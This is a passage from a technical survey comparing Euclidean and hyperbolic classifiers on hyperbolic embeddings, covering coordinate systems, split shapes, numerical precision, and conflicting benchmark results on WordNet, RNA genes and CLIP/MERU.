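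Distances also resemble those in a tree, where the path between two leaves runs up to their last common ancestor and down again. In the hyperbolic plane, two points that are each 5.29 from the centre, in directions at right angles, are 9.89 apart, which is 93% of the length of a path through the centre. In the flat plane they would be 7.49 apart, or 71%. With a suitable scale, the hyperbolic plane can hold any finite tree with arbitrarily little distortion of its distances. Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018) point out in *Hyperbolic Neural Networks* that flat space cannot do this for every tree, however many dimensions it has.

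The advantage can be large. On held-out links between general and specific nouns in WordNet, a database of English words, Alvarado quotes a mean average precision of 0.825 for five-dimensional hyperbolic embeddings and 0.024 for flat ones. But another flat model reached 0.545, so much of that gap came from how the models scored links. The curvature also matters only at some distance from the centre, because hyperbolic space is almost flat very close to it.

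### Distances and coordinates

The *Poincaré ball* represents hyperbolic space as the inside of a ball of radius 1. With a curvature of −1, the distance between points $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert p\rVert^2)(1-\lVert q\rVert^2)}\right)$$

The denominator shrinks towards zero near the edge of the ball, so small gaps between coordinates there correspond to large distances. For a point at radius $r$, the distance from the centre simplifies to

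$$d(0,p) = \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The hyperbolic distance from the centre is $\ln 19 = 2.94$ at radius 0.9 and $\ln 199 = 5.29$ at radius 0.99. Two points in the same direction at these radii are 0.09 apart in the ball's coordinates, but the hyperbolic distance between them is 2.35, which is most of the distance from the centre to the inner point.

Two other coordinate systems describe the same space. The *hyperboloid*, also called the Lorentz model, adds an extra coordinate $t$ to a list of ordinary coordinates $u$ and requires that $t^2 - \lVert u\rVert^2 = 1$ with $t > 0$. The *Klein model* divides $u$ by $t$, which puts every point back inside a ball of radius 1. The conversions are

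$$t = \frac{1+\lVert p\rVert^2}{1-\lVert p\rVert^2}, \qquad u = \frac{2p}{1-\lVert p\rVert^2}, \qquad k = \frac{u}{t} = \frac{2p}{1+\lVert p\rVert^2}$$

and the way back is $p = u/(1+t)$. A point at distance $d$ from the centre has $t = \cosh d$, $\lVert u\rVert = \sinh d$ and $\lVert k\rVert = \tanh d$. The same two points look very different in the three systems:

| | Inner point | Outer point |
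|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic distance from the centre | 2.94 | 5.29 |
| Poincaré radius | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Klein radius | 0.9945 | 0.99995 |
| Hyperboloid, length of $u$ | 9.47 | 99.50 |

For an embedding with curvature $-\kappa$, one multiplies its Poincaré coordinates by $\sqrt{\kappa}$ before using these formulas and divides the resulting distances by $\sqrt{\kappa}$.

The hyperbolic counterpart of a straight line is a *geodesic*, the shortest path between two points. In the Poincaré ball, geodesics through the centre are straight, and the rest are arcs of circles that meet the edge at right angles. In the Klein model, all geodesics are straight. A *geodesic hyperplane*, the counterpart of a flat plane, contains the whole geodesic between any two of its points.

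### Hyperbolic logistic regression

Ganea and colleagues started from the fact that the log-odds in ordinary logistic regression equal the length of the weight vector times the signed distance to the boundary. Their hyperbolic version uses the hyperbolic distance to a geodesic hyperplane instead. Each class $j$ has its own hyperplane, which passes through a point $q_j$ at right angles to a direction $a_j$. To score an embedding $p$, one first shifts the whole space so that $q_j$ moves to the centre. The shift uses *Möbius addition*,

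$$x \oplus y = \frac{(1 + 2x\cdot y + \lVert y\rVert^2)\,x + (1-\lVert x\rVert^2)\,y}{1 + 2x\cdot y + \lVert x\rVert^2\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

and takes $p$ to $m_j = (-q_j) \oplus p$. The score of class $j$ is then

$$s_j(p) = \alpha_j \operatorname{arsinh}\left(\frac{2\, m_j \cdot a_j}{(1-\lVert m_j\rVert^2)\,\lVert a_j\rVert}\right), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{2\lVert a_j\rVert}{1-\lVert q_j\rVert^2}$$

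The arsinh term is the signed distance from $p$ to the hyperplane, and $\alpha_j$ sets how steeply the score rises with that distance. The class probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If two classes have the same $\alpha$, the boundary between them is a geodesic hyperplane, but otherwise it can curve.

The distance has a simpler form on the hyperboloid. Cho, DeMeo and colleagues (2018) derived it in *Large-Margin Classification in Hyperbolic Space*, where they adapted the support vector machine. With weights $n$ for $u$ and $n_0$ for $t$, scaled so that $\lVert n\rVert^2 - n_0^2 = 1$, the signed distance is

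$$\operatorname{arsinh}(n \cdot u - n_0 t)$$

A linear classifier with weights $n$ and $n_0$ separates points $(t, u)$ on the hyperboloid with the plane $n \cdot u = n_0 t$, which passes through the origin of the surrounding space. The boundary is where this plane meets the hyperboloid. Every geodesic hyperplane can be formed this way, so the classifier needs no intercept.

Hyperbolic logistic regression is harder to fit than ordinary logistic regression, whose loss is convex. When a point is far on the wrong side of the boundary, its loss is close to $\alpha$ times its distance from the boundary. This distance grows only as the logarithm of $n \cdot u - n_0 t$, so the loss flattens out and is not convex. Two runs from different starting points can therefore end at different boundaries. The hyperbolic support vector machine has the same problem. *Robust Large-Margin Learning in Hyperbolic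 Space* (2020) attributes it to the requirement that $\lVert n\rVert$ exceed $|n_0|$, without which the plane would miss the hyperboloid and put every point in one class. Cho and colleagues start their search from an ordinary support vector machine fitted to the hyperboloid coordinates.

Researchers also use hyperbolic logistic regression on embeddings that were flat to begin with. Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2026), in *HypCBC*, froze image networks, passed their embeddings through a trained linear layer with 128 outputs $h$, mapped the result into the Poincaré ball and fitted hyperbolic logistic regression there. In Klein coordinates, their mapping amounts to

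$$k = \tanh(2\lVert h\rVert)\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

which keeps each point's direction and squeezes its length. A geodesic boundary is flat in $k$ but generally curved in $h$. If this probe beats a linear one, the reason may be that it can draw curved boundaries, and the images need not have any hierarchy.

### Geodesic and horosphere splits

Chlenski, Turok and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Hyperboloid Decision Tree Algorithms*, replaced the single-coordinate thresholds of an ordinary decision tree with geodesic hyperplanes. Their method, HyperDT, looks at one coordinate $u_i$ and the extra coordinate $t$, and sends a point to one side if

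$$u_i \sin\theta - t\cos\theta > 0$$

The angle $\theta$ serves as the threshold. The rest of the algorithm, including the impurity measure and the voting in a forest, is unchanged.

Since $t$ is always positive, dividing by $t \sin\theta$ turns this rule into $k_i > \cot\theta$, an ordinary threshold on a Klein coordinate. In *Even Faster Hyperbolic Random Forests*, Chlenski and Pe'er (2025) used this equivalence to replace HyperDT with a standard tree trained on Klein coordinates. They proved that the two methods give the same tree, except for ties, once the thresholds are moved to the hyperbolic midpoints. On 32,768 examples, the standard tree trained about 3,750 times faster.

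The correction to the thresholds can be large near the edge. Suppose the two points in the table above lie on the same axis and a cut falls between them. The midpoint of their Klein coordinates is 0.9972, which is a hyperbolic distance of 0.34 from the inner point and 2.01 from the outer one. The hyperbolic midpoint is at 0.9995. The correction affects only new points that fall between these two, and it hardly changed the accuracy in Chlenski and Pe'er's tests.

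Doorenbos, Márquez-Neila and colleagues (2023) built a different forest, HoroRF, in *Hyperbolic Random Forests*. It splits the space with *horospheres*. In the Poincaré ball, a horosphere is a sphere that touches the edge from inside at one point $w$, which is infinitely far from the centre. The split compares a threshold $b$ with the *Busemann function*,

$$B_w(p) = \log\frac{\lVert w-p\rVert^2}{1-\lVert p\rVert^2}$$

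This function measures how far a point is from $w$, relative to the centre. It is 0 at the centre, −2.94 at radius 0.9 in the direction of $w$, and +2.94 at radius 0.9 in the opposite direction.

Searching every horosphere would take too long, so at each node HoroRF trains one large-margin classifier per class to separate it from the rest, and keeps the horosphere that reduces impurity most. It also tries groups of classes, which it forms by repeatedly merging the two classes with the deepest common ancestor. It takes this ancestor to be the point nearest the centre on the geodesic between the class means. With $K$ classes, this makes $2K - 2$ candidates per node. Doorenbos and colleagues also give rare classes extra weight, because otherwise the best-scoring horosphere sometimes has all the points on one side.

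### The tangent-space shortcut

Many researchers avoid hyperbolic classifiers altogether by flattening the embedding first. The *tangent space* at the centre is a flat space that matches hyperbolic space closely near that point. The *logarithmic map* sends each point there, keeping its direction and its distance from the centre:

$$v = 2\operatorname{artanh}(\lVert p\rVert)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

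The points at radii 0.9 and 0.99 end up 2.94 and 5.29 from the centre, and any ordinary classifier can then be trained on the resulting vectors. Ganea and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 used here, so their vectors are half as long.

This map preserves distances from the centre but not distances between other points. The two points at right angles in the earlier example are 9.89 apart in hyperbolic space and 7.49 apart in the tangent space. Distances between branches shrink most, which can reduce the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour probe in particular.

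The result also depends on which point is at the centre. Hyperbolic space has no natural centre, and a Möbius shift can move any point to the centre without changing any distances. The shift maps geodesic hyperplanes to geodesic hyperplanes and horospheres to horospheres, but it changes the tangent coordinates in a way that no flat classifier can undo. Two copies of an embedding with identical distances can therefore get different scores.

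Adding layers to a probe doesn't necessarily make it more hyperbolic. Both Alvarado and Ganea et al. note that if every layer of a network maps its input to the tangent space at the centre, applies an ordinary layer and maps the result back to hyperbolic space, the maps between layers cancel. This leaves an ordinary network on the tangent coordinates, with one map at each end.

### Which boundaries are flat in which coordinates

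A linear probe with an intercept can draw any flat plane in the coordinates it gets. What these planes look like in hyperbolic space depends on the coordinates:

| Coordinates | Planes through the centre or origin | Other planes |
|---|---|---|
| Klein | geodesic hyperplanes | geodesic hyperplanes |
| Poincaré | geodesic hyperplanes | surfaces at a constant distance from a geodesic hyperplane |
| Tangent space | geodesic hyperplanes | none of the standard surfaces |
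| Hyperboloid | geodesic hyperplanes | constant-distance surfaces, horospheres and spheres |

The bottom row follows from writing a plane on the hyperboloid as $n \cdot u - n_0 t = c$. If $c = 0$, the plane passes through the origin and gives a geodesic hyperplane. Otherwise, the weights determine the boundary, which is a sphere if $|n_0| > \lVert n\rVert$, a horosphere if the two are equal, and a surface at constant distance from a geodesic hyperplane if $|n_0| < \lVert n\rVert$.

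The horosphere case can be checked directly. Expanding $\lVert w-p\rVert^2$ and converting to hyperboloid coordinates gives

$$B_w(p) = \log(t - w\cdot u)$$

so HoroRF's rule $B_w(p) < b$ is the same as $t - w \cdot u < e^b$, which is linear in $t$ and $u$. Ordinary logistic regression on hyperboloid coordinates can therefore draw every boundary that a single HoroRF or HyperDT split can draw. It can also draw the sphere $t = \cosh 4$, which separates points less than 4 from the centre from deeper ones. If the label is depth in a taxonomy, this "Euclidean" probe can represent it exactly, while a single geodesic hyperplane cannot.

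The shape of a classifier's boundaries therefore depends on the coordinates it is given. In their main tests, Chlenski and colleagues compared HyperDT with ordinary trees on hyperboloid coordinates. In these coordinates, a threshold on $t$ gives a sphere, and a threshold on some $u_i$ gives a geodesic hyperplane only when the threshold is zero. Ordinary trees on Klein coordinates would have been nearly identical to HyperDT.

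The choice of boundary matters most for labels that mark a branch. Suppose a branch starts at a distance of 3 from the centre, and a boundary crosses it there at right angles. The table gives the angle on either side of the branch's direction that falls beyond the boundary, at three distances from the centre:

| Boundary | At distance 4 | At distance 6 | At distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic hyperplane (flat in Klein coordinates) | 5.3° | 5.7° | 5.7° |
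| Flat in Poincaré coordinates | 20.1° | 24.5° | 25.1° |
| Flat in the tangent space | 41.4° | 60.0° | 72.5° |
| Horosphere | 2.8° | 1.2° | 0.2° |

A geodesic hyperplane cuts off a wedge of almost constant width, which suits a branch whose descendants stay within a fixed range of directions. A flat cut in the tangent space includes more of the neighbouring branches as depth increases. A horosphere narrows with depth, so it leaves out the branch's own deeper descendants. The horosphere would have to reach back to the centre to contain the whole 5.7° wedge out to a distance of 6 from the centre. To contain it out to 10, the horosphere would have to extend about 4 beyond the centre, where it would include parts of other branches. A forest can correct much of this with further splits, but needs more training data to do so.

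Changing only the coordinates could therefore change which of two embeddings of the same tree looks more separable. An embedding that separates branches by wide angles would do well with any of these boundaries, while one that packs many branches close together far from the centre would depend on geodesic boundaries.

### Different fits with the same boundary

Probes that can draw the same boundary may still fit different ones, because they assign different confidence to the same points. Suppose the boundary is a plane through the centre, the weight vector has length 1, and the two points from the first table are on the axis at right angles to the plane. Their log-odds and probabilities are:

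| Probe | Log-odds, inner and outer | Probability, inner and outer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear on Poincaré coordinates | 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.711 and 0.729 |
| Linear on Klein coordinates | 0.994 and 1.000 | 0.730 and 0.731 |
| Hyperbolic logistic regression, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.94 and 5.29 | 0.950 and 0.995 |
| Linear on hyperboloid coordinates | 9.47 and 99.50 | 0.9999 and 1.0000 |

The hyperboloid probe's log-odds grow as the hyperbolic sine of the distance to the boundary, which makes it very sensitive to mislabelled deep points. A single mislabelled leaf could move its boundary a long way. If the outer point were mislabelled, its loss would be 99.5 under this probe, compared with 5.3 under hyperbolic logistic regression and 1.3 under the Klein probe. The Klein probe barely distinguishes the two points, so it can't assign much higher confidence to the deeper one.

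On this axis, a linear probe on tangent coordinates gives the same log-odds as hyperbolic logistic regression, but off the axis the two differ. For a point at distance 5.29 from the centre, in a direction 60° from the axis, the tangent probe gives log-odds of 2.65 and hyperbolic logistic regression gives 4.60.

Whether these probes score differently depends on the metric. If they share the same boundary, they all have the same accuracy. Hyperbolic logistic regression with one hyperplane and the linear hyperboloid probe also have the same AUROC, since both rank points by their distance from the boundary. The Klein probe can rank points differently because its score also depends on their depth. Log loss differs across all of these probes.

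At a fixed $C$, an ordinary L2 penalty on the weights also favours embeddings whose classes divide near the centre. Suppose one geodesic hyperplane passes through the centre, another has its nearest point at distance 3 from the centre, and scores rise equally steeply with distance from each. On the hyperboloid, the squared weights sum to 1 for the first and to $\cosh^2 3 + \sinh^2 3 \approx 202$ for the second, so the penalty is about 200 times larger for the boundary that cuts off a distant branch. Cho and colleagues instead penalise $\lVert n\rVert^2 - n_0^2$, which is the same for both boundaries and doesn't change when the centre moves, but this makes the objective non-convex.

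### Points near the edge and limited precision

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which restricts how far from the centre they can represent hyperbolic points accurately. Mishne, Wan and colleagues (2022) worked out the limits in *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning*. In 64-bit arithmetic, a point about 38 from the centre has a Poincaré radius within about $10^{-16}$ of 1, which rounds to exactly 1. The rounded point is on the edge, infinitely far away, and the distance formula divides by zero. On the hyperboloid, the limit is a distance of about 19, beyond which $t^2 - 1$ rounds to $t^2$. Exceeding this limit is less serious, because the coordinates $u$ remain usable.

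Klein coordinates approach 1 twice as fast as Poincaré coordinates, so they also stop distinguishing points in the same direction beyond a distance of about 19 from the origin. In scikit-learn, whose trees convert their inputs to 32-bit numbers, this limit falls to about 9. With 16-bit numbers, *sHGCN* (2025) calculates that the usual map into hyperbolic space sends every vector longer than 5 to the boundary.

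Researchers disagree about which coordinate system is numerically safer. *GGBall* (2025) converted points back and forth and found errors of around $10^{-15}$ in the Poincaré ball but very large errors on the hyperboloid in high dimensions. Mishne and colleagues agree that the ball can represent points farther from the origin, but they show that gradient descent stalls near its edge. When a point is within $10^{-8}$ of the edge, a typical update is smaller than the rounding error, so in practice training can't use most of the region beyond a distance of 19. In a probe on frozen embeddings, this problem applies to the points $q_j$ that position the hyperplanes. Avoiding angles can also help. In 10,000 comparisons of HyperDT with its Klein version, 9,934 splits matched exactly and 43 were ties. The Klein version found the better split in the other 23, where HyperDT's angles were mostly close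 to the values at which the boundary reaches the edge.

The common remedy is to pull points back from the edge. This can affect a comparison, because a fixed limit removes more from an embedding that stores information far out than from one that stays near the centre. Ganea and colleagues limited the radius to $1 - 10^{-5}$, so no point could be more than 12.2 from the centre. Di Salvo and colleagues shortened every vector longer than 1 before mapping it into the ball, which keeps all points within a distance of 2. A circle of radius 2 is only 1.8 times as long as in flat space, so their probe used a mildly curved region.

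### What standardising breaks

Standardising the coordinates can break a hyperbolic probe, although it is often sensible for a flat linear one. HyperDT's planes must pass through the origin, and its rule relies on $t$ being positive. If the training data consisted of the two points in the first table, subtracting the mean would change their $t$ values from 9.5 and 99.5 to −45 and +45. A plane through the new origin usually doesn't pass through the old one, so it isn't a geodesic hyperplane. Dividing by the standard deviations causes a further problem, because the points then no longer satisfy $t^2 - \lVert u\rVert^2 = 1$.

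The failure is easier to notice in the Poincaré ball. If a coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, standardising changes a value of 0.9 to 3, which puts the point outside the ball, where the distance formula is not valid. An ordinary forest on Klein coordinates is unaffected because its thresholds move with the data, though any correction to hyperbolic midpoints has to use the original values. A linear probe with an intercept is also unaffected, except that standardising changes the effect of its penalty.

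The scale of a flat embedding determines how far from the centre it lands in hyperbolic space. A standardised embedding with 768 coordinates has a typical length of about 28. Ganea and colleagues' map would put it at a distance of about 55, which is too far out for 64-bit numbers to represent in the Poincaré ball. If the researcher instead shortens all vectors to a length of at most 1, almost every point lands at the same distance from the centre. The probe can then use only their directions, and the embedding loses the depth that hyperbolic space was supposed to represent.

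## Tests of Euclidean and hyperbolic classifiers on the same embeddings

When Chlenski and colleagues tested three random forests on hyperbolic embeddings of microbial RNA genes, each forest got its highest score on a different embedding. They had trained a network to embed 1.26 million gene sequences in 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions so that the distance between two embeddings matches the number of edits that turn one sequence into the other. The forests then predicted which of six phyla (major groups of bacteria) a sequence came from.

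The forests were HyperRF, which is the forest version of HyperDT and splits along geodesic hyperplanes; scikit-learn's ordinary forest; and HoroRF, which splits along horospheres. The scores are micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every example has one label, from cross-validation on 800 sequences:

| Dimensions | HyperRF | Ordinary forest | HoroRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **84.96** | 82.03 | 65.70 |
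| 8 | 82.03 | **86.34** | 57.69 |
| 16 | 82.44 | 84.44 | **85.49** |

The three forests do best on the same embeddings with 100, 200 and 400 sequences. But Chlenski and colleagues tested only whether one classifier beat another on the same embedding, not the differences between embeddings down the table's columns. They also seem to have trained only one embedding per width, so the result applies to these particular embeddings and not to width in general. The forests were small, with 12 trees of depth three at most.

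The disagreement appears only when trees are combined into forests, which suggests that the shapes of the splits don't cause it. With single trees, geodesic and ordinary splits gave nearly identical results. HyperDT scored 84.49, 80.76 and 79.21 on the three embeddings, and scikit-learn's tree scored 84.50, 80.76 and 79.22. Both trees scored highest on the 4-dimensional embedding. The ordinary forest scored 2.5 points below the ordinary tree in 4 dimensions but 5.6 points above it in 8 dimensions. HyperRF scored slightly higher than HyperDT in both.

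The reversal between these two forests may come from how they sample coordinates. By default, scikit-learn's forest tries a random subset of the coordinates at each split, whereas Chlenski and colleagues describe HyperRF only as resampling the training examples. If HyperRF tries every coordinate, the reversal may have little to do with hyperbolic geometry.

HoroRF's better results with 16 dimensions are weak evidence, but for a different reason. Its score on the 8-dimensional embedding fell from 70.80 with 100 sequences to 57.69 with 800. More data shouldn't lower a classifier's score by 13 points, so the fitting probably went wrong.

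The forests' rankings of the embeddings were more alike on a second dataset, a network of political blogs that link to each other. All three forests scored highest on the 16-dimensional embeddings, and the four embedding widths ranked in the same order for HyperRF and the ordinary forest.

### The effect of coordinates and depth

In these tests the ordinary trees worked on hyperboloid coordinates, in which most of their splits are not geodesic. Chlenski and colleagues also tried other coordinates, on 800 points from two bell-shaped clusters in hyperbolic space:

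| Classifier | Coordinates | 2 dimensions | 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperDT | hyperboloid | 91.88 | 99.30 |
| Ordinary tree | hyperboloid | 90.16 | 98.34 |
| Ordinary tree | Klein | 91.89 | 99.29 |
| Ordinary tree | Poincaré | 91.85 | 99.30 |
| Ordinary tree | tangent space | 91.86 | 99.15 |
| HyperRF | hyperboloid | 91.91 | 99.42 |
| Ordinary forest | hyperboloid | 89.80 | 98.40 |
| Ordinary forest | Poincaré | 92.26 | 99.45 |

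Changing the coordinates alone removed the ordinary tree's disadvantage. In two dimensions, the ordinary forest on Poincaré coordinates beat HyperRF by a statistically significant margin. In the main benchmark, HyperDT scored highest among the trees in 28 of 36 settings, but it beat scikit-learn's tree significantly in only seven. Five of those seven were on clusters like these, so they mostly show that hyperboloid coordinates suit an ordinary tree badly.

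Hyperbolic logistic regression had no clear advantage on the clusters either. In two dimensions, it scored 88.65 and ordinary logistic regression scored 90.11. In four, they scored 99.41 and 99.20, respectively, and in 8 and 16, both scored at least 99.96. An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) scored only 79.06 in 8 dimensions, where ordinary logistic regression scored 99.97. The SVM's settings probably caused its low score, since a simple boundary clearly exists.

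Limiting the depth of the trees favours whichever split shape fits the data best. On the two-dimensional clusters, HyperRF led both other forests when the trees were shallow, but the lead shrank as Chlenski and colleagues raised the maximum depth from 1 to 20. Doorenbos and colleagues found something similar on an artificial tree whose nodes they had divided into five classes. They compared HoroRF with an oblique forest, whose flat splits can point in any direction:

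| Maximum depth | HoroRF | Oblique forest, ball coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 67.4 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| 10 | 99.3 | 99.1 |

Nearly all of HoroRF's lead came from the first split, so a comparison using very shallow trees is weak evidence of how deeper trees would perform.

### CLIP and MERU under several probes

Chlenski and colleagues also compared two trained models directly. CLIP is a network that matches images with captions, and MERU is a version of it that places both in hyperbolic space. Both models first compute an ordinary flat embedding of the image (the encoder output), then apply a linear projection and a final map. For CLIP, the final map rescales every vector to length one. For MERU, it sends the vector into hyperbolic space. The task was to sort photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and the forests had ten trees of depth five at most:

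| Embedding | Probe | CLIP | MERU | MERU's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | Logistic regression, developers' figures | 89.60 | 89.70 | 0.10 |
| Encoder output | Logistic regression, rerun | 87.60 | 90.15 | 2.55 |
| Encoder output | Ordinary forest | 82.00 | 86.05 | 4.05 |
| After projection | Ordinary forest | 84.20 | 84.85 | 0.65 |
| After projection and map | Ordinary forest | 84.00 | 85.10 | 1.10 |

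MERU leads in every row, so the ranking doesn't depend on the probe, but the size of the lead does. Chlenski and colleagues took the forest results on encoder outputs as a sign that MERU's embeddings are more separable. With the better-scoring logistic regression on CLIP, however, MERU's lead is only a tenth of a point.

HyperRF reached 86.20 on MERU's final embedding, the best score of any forest. CLIP has no corresponding score because its embedding isn't hyperbolic. Using the best available probe for each model would therefore mean choosing from one more probe for MERU than for CLIP.

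### Opposite results on WordNet

The best-known evidence for hyperbolic logistic regression comes from WordNet's noun hierarchy, in which "dog" is below "mammal", which is below "animal". Ganea and colleagues took Poincaré embeddings of all 82,115 entries and tested how well classifiers could decide whether a noun belonged to a given branch. They compared hyperbolic logistic regression with Euclidean logistic regression, which they applied to both the Poincaré coordinates and tangent-space coordinates.

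They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged nouns that belong to the branch) with recall (the share of the branch that the classifier finds). Each cell gives hyperbolic logistic regression first, then the ordinary kind on Poincaré coordinates, then the ordinary kind on tangent coordinates:

| Branch | 3 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 91.9 / 68.4 / 62.6 | 99.3 / 99.4 / 98.3 |
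| Group | 89.9 / 63.6 / 62.0 | 91.9 / 91.4 / 91.4 |
| Worker | 24.1 / 22.4 / 22.6 | 66.8 / 47.3 / 36.7 |
| Mammal | 87.5 / 44.7 / 44.9 | 91.4 / 77.8 / 56.1 |

The hyperbolic version usually scores highest, sometimes by more than 40 points, though the gap closes for the two largest branches in ten dimensions. For workers and mammals in ten dimensions, the ranking of the three versions matches the width of the wedge that each boundary cuts off. The geodesic boundary cuts off the narrowest wedge, and the tangent-space boundary cuts off the widest.

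The choice of probe also affected which embedding scored higher. For "group", the 3-dimensional embedding scored higher than the 5-dimensional one with hyperbolic logistic regression (89.9 against 87.9), but lower with ordinary logistic regression on Poincaré coordinates (63.6 against 67.8). Each score comes from three runs, and the 95% interval on the 89.9 is ±2.7, so the 3-dimensional embedding's lead with the hyperbolic probe could be noise.

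Doorenbos and colleagues seem to contradict all this. They also separated WordNet branches, but hyperbolic logistic regression scored close to zero on every one, while an ordinary random forest often did very well. Their metric was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over all levels of recall. The last two columns are not from their paper. They follow from the number of nouns in each class of the test set and give the AUPR of a random ranking and of a ranking that puts every member of the branch last:

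| Branch | Ordinary forest | Hyperbolic logistic regression | Linear SVM | Random ranking | Members last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 98.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Group | 96.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| Worker | 70.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Mammal | 99.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Tree | 75.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Solid | 92.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Occupation | 59.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
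| Rodent | 34.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Doorenbos and colleagues concluded that the SVMs could not handle such unbalanced classes, but the most likely explanation is that the evaluation used the SVM's scores with the wrong sign. The linear SVM scored about half as high as a classifier that had learned nothing would. To score that low, it had to rank almost all the members near the bottom, which it could not do without information about the classes.

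Their other results support this. An SVM with curved boundaries reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 over classes) of 80.0 on a five-class task that included "mammal". On the "mammal" branch alone, the same kind of SVM had an AUPR of 0.7.

Hyperbolic logistic regression also scored below a random ranking on five of the eight branches, so the same fault may have affected it. Its near-zero scores are therefore poor evidence that the method fails on WordNet.

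The tasks with several classes are better evidence, because there the classifiers had to name a class and the sign of a score couldn't matter. Hyperbolic logistic regression did badly on these too:

| Classes | Hyperbolic logistic regression | Linear SVM | Ordinary forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbouring branches | 29.0 | 48.8 | 89.7 |
| Five nested branches | 57.6 | 59.7 | 91.7 |
| Two pairs of nested branches | 35.9 | 35.6 | 81.5 |

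(Each task also has a class for all remaining nouns.) The conflict with Ganea and colleagues is thus smaller than it looks, but it remains, because hyperbolic logistic regression clearly beats a flat linear classifier in only one of the two papers.

### Why the WordNet results differ

Ganea and colleagues embedded the hierarchy with the original Poincaré method, while Doorenbos and colleagues embedded the same hierarchy with entailment cones, a later method that places the descendants of each noun inside a cone. Logistic regression has only one boundary in a binary task, so it depends on each branch lying on one side of a geodesic, whereas a forest can cover a branch with many separate regions. If the entailment-cone embeddings scatter the branches more, that alone could explain why the forest did so much better.

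The training batches also differed. Ganea and colleagues filled every batch of 16 with equal numbers of members and non-members. Doorenbos and colleagues kept the natural proportions and gave rare classes more weight in the loss. Only 110 of their 65,691 training nouns were rodents. With random batches of 512, the largest size they tried, about 42% of batches would contain no rodent at all, and in the others one or two nouns would carry a very large weight. The resulting erratic updates are a particular problem for hyperbolic logistic regression, whose loss is not convex. This can't be the full explanation, however, because a batch of 512 would contain about 25 animals, and the "animal" score was also close to zero.

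Hyperbolic logistic regression did much better when the classes were balanced. Doorenbos and colleagues also trained a hyperbolic image network on CIFAR-10 and on STL10, a similar collection of photographs, and measured the distance between the predicted and true classes in a class hierarchy, where lower is better. Hyperbolic logistic regression scored 10.2 on CIFAR-10 and 22.4 on STL10, and HoroRF scored 9.9 and 22.3. This fits the idea that imbalance or optimisation caused much of the trouble on WordNet, though these embeddings differ from the WordNet ones in other ways too.

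The lack of tuning may have affected the results of Ganea and colleagues in the opposite direction. They trained every probe for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, and used different optimisers for the Euclidean and hyperbolic versions. Poincaré coordinates bunch up near the edge of the ball, so a Euclidean probe may need large weights to separate them, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

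F1 can also make a moderate difference look large when members are rare. The test set for "worker" had 254 members among more than 16,000 nouns. A classifier that found every worker but also flagged 11% of the other nouns would have an F1 of about 22 and a balanced accuracy of about 94%. All three probes had an F1 close to 22 in three dimensions.

Micro-F1 can be high even when a classifier never identifies a rare class. Chlenski and colleagues tested their trees on samples of 1,000 nouns from the embeddings that Doorenbos and colleagues had used. On "rodent", HyperDT scored 99.83 and scikit-learn's tree scored 99.78. Only 0.17% of the nouns are rodents, so a rule that always answers "not a rodent" would also score about 99.83.

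### Curved splits and tilted splits

HoroRF beat the ordinary forest by several points on the hardest WordNet branches, either because its splits are curved or because they can tilt. The oblique forest helps to separate these two explanations, because its splits tilt but are flat. Doorenbos and colleagues ran both flat forests on the original ball coordinates and again after mapping the embeddings to flat space. The table gives the AUPR on four branches:

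| Branch | Ordinary, ball | Ordinary, mapped | Oblique, ball | Oblique, mapped | HoroRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 70.0 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
| Tree | 75.8 | 77.2 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| Occupation | 59.8 | 63.4 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 65.6 |
| Rodent | 34.5 | 28.6 | 38.2 | 29.3 | 39.0 |

On ball coordinates, the oblique forest scored within a point of HoroRF on all eight branches, including the four not shown. Most of HoroRF's lead over the ordinary forest on "occupation" and "rodent" therefore seems to come from tilting its splits rather than curving them.

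Doorenbos and colleagues concluded that flat classifiers do better on ball coordinates than on mapped ones. That holds for the oblique forest on most branches. The ordinary forest did better on ball coordinates for five branches and on mapped ones for three. Mapping fairly clearly helped it on "occupation", where the scores are 3.6 points apart with standard deviations of about one. Ball coordinates seem to do much better on "rodent", but the mapped scores there varied by six or seven points between runs.

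With several classes, the effect of mapping again depended on the classifier. On the nested branches, mapping lowered the linear SVM's score from 59.7 to 51.0 and left the score of the SVM with curved boundaries at 89.8. On the pairs of nested branches, mapping raised the score of the SVM with curved boundaries from 70.8 to 73.8.

HoroRF and HyperRF also ranked differently in two sets of tests, each scoring higher in those run by its own developers. Doorenbos and colleagues compared them on eight datasets, where HoroRF averaged 70.4 and HyperRF 68.3. In the tests by Chlenski and colleagues, HoroRF was 24 points behind HyperRF on the 8-dimensional RNA embedding. Doorenbos and colleagues used 100 trees and tuned when each tree should stop splitting, while Chlenski and colleagues used 12 shallow trees.

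### Support vector machines on network embeddings

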